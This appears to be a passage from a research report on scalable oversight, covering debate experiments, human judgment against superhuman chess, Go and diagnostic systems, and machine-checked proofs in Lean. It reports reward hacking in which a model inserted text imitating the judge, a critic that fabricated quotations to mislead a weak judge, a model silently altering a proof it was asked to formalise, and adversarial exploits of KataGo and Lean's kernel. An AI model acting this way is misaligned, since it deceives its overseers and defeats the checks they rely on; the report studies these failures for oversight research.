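Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied judges close to this point. The judges were small models that answered only about 20% of the expert-level questions correctly without help. Two stronger models had given different answers, one of them right. After the stronger models debated, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as good as a coin toss between the two answers. They reached 57.0% when each stronger model wrote its arguments separately, and 62.1% when the two discussed the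 question and could change their minds.

The discussions ended in agreement at least 96% of the time. One judge then accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it added almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues assume that the stronger models are honest, but two dishonest models could agree on a false answer. Even with honest models, always accepting the better model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, more often than any of the three methods. For one pair of stronger models, the researchers also compared judges of different strengths. Discussion did better than debate with the weakest judges and worse with the stronger judges, which could presumably make use of the arguments.

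### Training against a weak judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once a system starts learning what the judge will approve. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge provides the scores. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge.

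Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers approved. It began adding text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model learned to play both the solver and a critic whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. The judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, while accuracy without a critic declined. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

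Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's work and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which involved no training, replies had changed very few verdicts. Replies may matter mainly when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to exploit it.

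Debate training also needed a strict word limit. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that models will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic with 150 words may not have room to explain the subtle errors that people would most need help with.

One of their side experiments gives less support to the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. Another version of the critic had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so the critic was capable of making that distinction, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

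### Questions with known answers

As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers already knew the answers to all of these tasks. Without those answers, developers couldn't measure whether a critic was better than the judge or whether a word limit was working as intended. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on the intended kind of task before relying on them. For an AI research plan or a long-term economic policy, developers would have to run that test on easier questions with known answers, and a judge who checks the critic carefully on those may not do so on harder ones.

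None of the studies systematically widened the gap between human judges and AI debaters, so any claim about the effect of a much larger gap is partly a guess. If the gap stops growing while people can still check the main point of a critique, a better critic should help them judge better. Oversight would probably still require several independent judges and some protection against tricks, but the experiments suggest that both are possible. If the gap keeps growing, people will either check only the parts they understand or accept what the critic says.

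AI judges could take over some of the checking, as in nested oversight. The judge in the DeepMind experiment was only slightly weaker than the system it judged, and Kenton and colleagues note that developers might well use each generation of models to judge the next. They also note that their two models had similar designs and training, and warn that people judging a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

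## Human judgment where machines are already better: chess, Go and medicine

In chess, Go and some kinds of medical diagnosis, AI systems are already much better than most or all people. People can usually find out whether the human or the machine was right, because a game has a winner and later tests can confirm a diagnosis. These fields therefore show how useful human judgment still is when the capability gap is large.

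According to the website *AI in Chess* (2026), the chess engine Stockfish has an Elo rating above 3,700, about 820 points higher than any human has reached. With that gap, the best human would win about 1 game in 113. The gap is approximate, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other. Stockfish's rating is also higher than some estimates of 3,600 for perfect play, so either those estimates were too low or the two scales don't match.

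### How much is a rook worth?

Handicap games, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, also measure the gap by showing how much extra material a person needs for a fair match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which the engine Leela started without a rook. Masters used to assume that an extra rook guaranteed them a win. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing quickly on a home computer and handling up to 12 games at once.

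The same report estimates that in slow chess, a player with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match, and a player with an extra knight needs about 2600. So an extra knight makes up for a skill gap of very roughly 1,000 points.

Extra material helps human players more when they have more time. In games with about three minutes per player, Leela played without one rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and still won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance was about 600 points better than in the slow games. Knight handicaps show a similar pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in 15-minute games. Blass's forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led 4–3 with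 one game to play in a slow match in January 2025.

People overseeing an AI system may also start with advantages, such as control of its electricity and permissions, that work like extra pieces in chess. The chess results suggest that such advantages can offset a very large gap in skill, but much less so when people have to act fast. Even with the advantage, people may need to play almost perfectly. Everyone who beat Leela after starting a rook ahead scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in handicap games, an engine needs to keep up the tension much more than it needs to find the best move. It may even give away more pawns to keep the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake.

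### When a human partner stops helping

A person might still improve an engine's play by working with it. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed people to use engines during games. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that "centaurs", people who consulted an engine but made the final decisions themselves, consistently came first, even though engines were already stronger than any human.

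The evidence on move quality is less clear. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from these tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched those of a later, stronger engine. They took slightly less than their share when performances were ranked by average error size.

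*AI in Chess* dates the end of the centaur era to about 2014. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that as engines improve, people get fewer chances to improve a move but can still spoil one. A possible exception is correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think. Some players believe people still help there, but so many top games end in draws that it is hard to tell. A better test would match an expert with an engine against a novice with the same engine.

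Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated human-machine chess teams with two programs. Maia imitates human players rated around 1900, while Leela learned only by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one. With a version of Leela about as strong as Maia, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent, Leela alone scored 35%, and the team with the best realistic manager scored 54%. With much stronger versions of Leela, no team with a realistic manager did better than Leela alone.

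Maia could still help, however. An idealised manager that could simulate how the game would continue got much better results from even the most unequal teams, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia's useful contributions came in a few important decisions, which nobody without that foresight could reliably identify. Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty in choosing between human and AI answers.

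The gap between people and engines in chess must be bounded, because nothing can play better than perfectly, but people are now nearly useless as judges of an engine's moves.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People can also try to narrow the gap by learning from the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to plans. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800.

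The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. One of AlphaZero's plans was to advance a pawn near its own king, which goes against what most players learn. A grandmaster called this "not natural", but went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to solving two. A grandmaster failed to learn another concept, finding AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missing it in a new puzzle afterwards.

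The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The new puzzles may also have been easier. But it is some evidence that people, or at least a few of the world's best players, can learn to understand a much more capable system.

The study counted a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who had learned a concept perfectly would also have copied any mistake AlphaZero made. Learning to predict a system can help an overseer see what it is planning, but the overseer still needs another way to tell whether the plan is good.

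Professional Go players have learned from machines on a larger scale. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other in games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence began to rise after 2008, peaked in the years after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and has stayed high. Professionals now play positions almost as interdependent as those in engines' games, but they handle them less well. Their error rate climbs as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low.

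### Beating a superhuman Go program

Much weaker players can sometimes find serious mistakes in a superhuman system. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

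It won because KataGo badly misjudged the safety of certain groups of stones. Human experts learned to exploit the same weakness and could consistently beat several superhuman programs.

The weakness was hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the problem to its training. The original attacker then lost every game, but after more training it won 92%.
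- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. A new attacker then won 81% of its games against the final version, using less than 5% as much computing as the defence.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

*Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker still won 27% of its games against KataGo, down from 65%, when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. These results are from 2024, and newer defences may work better.

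Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original one, and Tseng and colleagues say people can easily learn to deal with all of them. So a system can be far better than people on average and still make errors that an amateur can recognise. This result is one of the most encouraging for human overseers from any game.

However, the attackers had good conditions for finding those errors, because they could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked and knew after each game whether an attack had worked. Developers can test an AI model in a similar way before releasing it, but only for failures they can recognise. The failed defences also suggest that finding a flaw can be much easier than fixing it. That matters for nested oversight, because an AI overseer with a blind spot like KataGo's could be much better than people on average and still lose to a system that had found the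 blind spot.

### How far ahead is AI in diagnosis?

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, of an AI system for diagnosing patients. The system simulates a panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then updates its diagnosis as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

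These physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for the hardest cases. The study compared the system alone with doctors without it, so it measures the capability gap, not the effect of human review.

The gap shows how careful a reviewer would have to be. If the physicians' errors on the hard cases were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in about nine out of ten hard cases where only one of the two had the correct diagnosis.

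The gap was smaller in another study of emergency patients. An OpenAI model was right or close to right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model used only text, while doctors also have to consider images, sounds and how the patient behaves.

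### Doctors working with AI

Giving doctors an AI that diagnoses better than they do doesn't always improve their diagnoses much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

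People with less experience often gain more from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 physicians on five cases of rare blood disease. Specialists did better at first, but the differences between experience levels disappeared once everyone had seen the AI's suggestions. This is good for patients if the suggestions are right, but if everyone ends up giving the AI's answer, a specialist's review adds little protection when the AI is wrong.

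Results in radiology are also mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ordinary AI advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, but the format of the advice made a large difference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI help made some radiologists more accurate and others less so, and there was no clear way to predict which.

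### When human review adds accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding them lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than the people alone.

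Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision.

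A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the share of cases in which people overrule the AI. Within those cases, let h be how often the people are right and a how often the AI is right. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer,

change in accuracy = s × (h − a)

For example, the hotel reviewers would lose 4 points of accuracy if they overruled the AI on 20% of reviews and were right in 40% of those cases. People can be worse than an AI on average and still add accuracy, provided they overrule it mainly when it is wrong. As the capability gap grows, the best policy is usually to overrule the AI less often.

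More recent AI systems have not solved the problem. Recchia and colleagues noted that the 2022–23 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' data showed no clear gain or loss from combining people with AI, which might have meant that the disadvantage was disappearing. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), which covered 420 papers about generative AI, again found that combinations beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and AI agents selected and read the papers, with only small checks by the researchers.

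People are most likely to add accuracy when their errors differ from the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. The experiments on confirmation bias suggest that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may judge less independently.

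Clear outcomes should also help, because people can use them to learn when to defer to the machine. A chess player who overrules an engine knows within hours how the game ended, but an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of learning.

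Results may be even better if people don't review everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### Why open-ended work may be different

Chess and Go have fixed rules and an agreed goal, and most diagnoses have an answer that doctors can eventually confirm. An economic policy or a plan for alignment research may have none of these. People would then find it much harder to measure an AI's accuracy, discover its blind spots through repeated trials, or learn when to defer to it. Chess, Go and medical diagnosis therefore look like a best case for human oversight.

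Chess and Go may make people look less useful than they are, because the rules define what winning means, whereas a system that plans a city has to learn what the residents want. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding people to AI lowered performance on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. It appeared to improve performance on tasks that involved creating something, but that gain was not statistically significant, and AI systems have become much better at creative work since then.

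Finally, none of these systems, including KataGo, acted to hide its mistakes from a reviewer, and nobody trained the diagnostic systems to make errors that doctors would miss. The handicap engines come closest, since they steer opponents into positions where mistakes are likely, and they can beat masters even when they start without a rook.

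## Computer-checked proofs in mathematics

In chess, Go and medicine, people wait for a result to learn whether the human or the machine was right. In mathematics they can often find out sooner if the answer comes with a proof that a computer can check. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and mathematicians accepted the most famous of these within a day, before anyone understood the proof. They relied on a proof checker, a small program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows logically.

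### How a proof checker works

Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof checker most mathematicians use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's appeal to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

To use Lean, someone first writes a statement in its formal language. A person or an AI then supplies a proof, which is a sequence of steps that Lean's rules permit. For a very small example, let p and q be any two claims, and take the statement that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The proof has four lines:

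1. p and q (given)
2. q (the right-hand part of line 1)
3. p (the left-hand part of line 1)
4. q and p (lines 2 and 3 joined together)

The part of Lean called the kernel checks that a rule allows each line. If line 1 had been "p or q", the kernel would have rejected line 2, because "p or q" can be true when q is false. A serious proof may have millions of steps, but the kernel checks them all the same way.

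Whether a proof passes the check does not depend on who or what proposed its steps. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". If the kernel and its rules are sound, a false statement has no proof that the kernel would accept, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one. An overseer can therefore ask for any number of attempts without the kernel accepting a bad proof.

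The overseer doesn't need to be a mathematician. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs from a large OpenAI release and checking that they were internally consistent, and adds, "not that I understood any of them".

### The record of 2026

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 needed repairs, which is normal in frontier mathematics. The 372 problems were among about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, and the company counted 63%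 of the 372 as fully solved.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that the code prevented errors, because all three withdrawals stem from a single mistake, and a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of having no code.

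The largest test came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

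Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day and certified the proof.

| Question | What people did for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | They used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that experts had vetted |
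| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers all accepted it |

A human proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day and was received very differently. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

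A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper's claims. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying manuscripts make further claims, for example that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. The Lean proof provides no evidence about those further claims.

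### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. His two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it, so people would notice the mistake when nobody could prove the statement. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If someone had accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

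Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects the company published before some of the formal versions were finished. But anyone who had heard only that the papers "came with Lean code" could have been misled into thinking it did.

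Reading the statement can be a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

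He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were so loose that it covered every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and uninformative. An honest system might make that mistake only rarely, but a system rewarded for producing accepted proofs would have a reason to write loose definitions.

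This is one reason Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues object to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They are generally optimistic about AI, but they expect a poorly done effort would waste resources and probably "do lasting damage". Later work can rely on Mathlib's definitions because human experts have carefully checked them. If people build on thousands of definitions that nobody has read, one bad definition could spoil many theorems.

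Answering Buzzard's second question, whether the code compiles, can require more computing power than a reviewer has. Anthropic once asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until he could compile it, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Reviewers who depend on a developer's computers are less independent than they look, so it helps that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof.

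### When the checker was wrong

A proof checker depends on its kernel to reject invalid proofs, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI and published it on 25 July.

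Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and an invalid expression was hidden there in the proof. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the bug would have let someone "prove" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

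Many users protect themselves by running a second, independently written checker. The most widely used one, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. It checked the part that the kernel missed, but a different bug let the hidden expression through. nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel, but Kumar's project used an older version.

Two checkers would rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but an AI can search for an expression that both wrongly accept. The capability gap therefore still matters when a checker has bugs, because a more capable AI will be better at finding them.

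Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case of one catching a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and he compares relying on one to towing a spare car that doesn't work when the first breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught them all. This partly answers Paulson, although these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof anyone had relied on.

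Other parts of the software can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026), a security researcher at Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem that appears on screen with Lean's marks of approval. The fault was outside the kernel, in how Lean extracts pieces of text. His team found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and newer versions of Lean fix it.

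The best remedy for bugs in the kernel is a checker that has itself been proved never to accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one such checker, con-leche, which Breitner built after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision. He built it as a precaution, since he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

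People still have to trust a few things. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura notes that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, that the proof assumes standard set theory is consistent, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. Some assumption like the one about set theory is unavoidable because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent system that can express enough mathematics can't prove its own consistency.

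These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that a superhuman prover is trustworthy, and people can take their time testing them. The remaining practical problem is the size of proof libraries. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current way of running separate checkers won't scale to the libraries of more than a billion lines that some people now propose.

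### The written proof may be a different proof

Most people who want to understand a result read a written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why a Lean check shouldn't reassure them about that proof. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it succeeds if Lean accepts the translation, whether or not the two arguments match.

In one example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem but not the user's proof.

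In 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper with accompanying Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that some of the paper's intermediate estimates are stronger than those in the code, and that the code reaches its own by a different argument. They say that Lean hasn't shown the paper to be right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Readers can trust the theorem, but they should read the paper as critically as any other.

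Any overseer who relies on explanations will face the same problem. An AI's answer can be correct and its explanation wrong, and checking the answer won't reveal this. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is in general even harder than the halting problem. Like other results of this kind, this one concerns the worst case, and in practice a chatbot helped them find the mismatches.

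### True, but nobody knows why

Speaking about the Riemann hypothesis, Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish them.

Few experts seem to doubt the result for that reason. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought distilling the ideas would take years. Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

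In a summer lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) wants authors to show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on their result before it is published. For him, a proof that nobody can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He doesn't dispute that such a theorem is true, but he thinks mathematicians also want proofs to produce new techniques, train students and connect one subject to another. Solving problems used to be a good sign that all of this was happening, he thinks, but the number of solved problems is a much weaker sign once AI can solve them without these benefits.

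AI can help explain proofs, but how well it does so is disputed. De Moura says in a set of slides that AI can explain formal proofs, and that formal mathematics is easier to read than ordinary papers because readers can click on any term to see its definition. Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed". He finds that AI often explains trivial steps at length but passes quickly over the new ideas, or even obscures them. He also worries that AI-written proofs may become too smooth. Human authors usually show where they found a step difficult, perhaps with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down.

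AI proofs may also become less like human proofs as the mathematics gets harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cite. The AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and they were more likely to diverge from the human proofs on propositions with more complex proofs. Euclid's geometry is very different from current research, so this is only weak evidence about how AI proofs will differ there.

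Someone must also decide which theorems are worth proving. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had helped choose the problems on that list. If people can't follow the proofs and also leave the ranking to AI, they will know that many theorems are true without much idea of what the theorems are for. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

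### Which kind of knowledge oversight needs

An overseer often needs to know only that a claim is true. Suppose an AI designs a railway timetable and proves that it never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. The railway can rely on this without anyone following the proof. But a timetable with no trains also satisfies the statement, and so does one that leaves passengers waiting for nine hours. People can notice these problems without understanding the proof, but they have to understand the statement and what they want from a railway.

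Knowing why a result holds is more useful when circumstances change. An engineer who knows why a timetable is safe can guess whether it will still be safe after a new station opens. But with a capable AI and a proof checker, the engineer could ask for a new proof instead, as long as the request included the new station.

Whether this kind of oversight still works across an unbounded gap depends largely on who writes the statements to be proved. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to certify because people had written and vetted the formal statement before the proof existed, and a more capable prover would not have made that statement harder to read. But if AI systems generate their own questions using terms they have invented, people will have to read longer and less familiar definitions to understand a theorem. Computers would still check the proofs just as reliably, but people would understand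 a shrinking share of what had been proved.

A proof checker can't test most of what overseers want to know, such as whether a system is honest, because these questions aren't precise enough. People therefore need to understand the reasons or find other evidence. Progress in mathematics could make this more urgent. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, reliable tests will help produce systems far more capable than people, and people will have to oversee those systems on tasks they can't reliably test.

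## Proofs about software and proposals to prove AI systems safe

A proof checker can also verify claims about programs, including ones that steer vehicles or move money. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A person or an AI must then prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Ordinary testing can't give this assurance because it covers only the inputs someone tried.

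A hospital might use a program to sort its waiting list, where each patient has an urgency score from 1 to 5. A first specification might require only that the scores never decrease from one patient to the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input rules that program out, and someone can then prove that a real sorting program meets both requirements. But if the hospital gives its most urgent patients a 5, the program will put them at the bottom of the list. The proof will still be valid, because the program meets the specification and the mistake is that the specification doesn't match the hospital's scoring.

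AI-written code can also pass verification because its specification requires nothing of it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines programs in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier accepts code even if its only guarantee is a condition that is always true. The paper proposes an automatic filter that requires at least one guarantee to mention a definition from a separate specification file. The filter can't check whether that definition is meaningful, so a person still has to read it.

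### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

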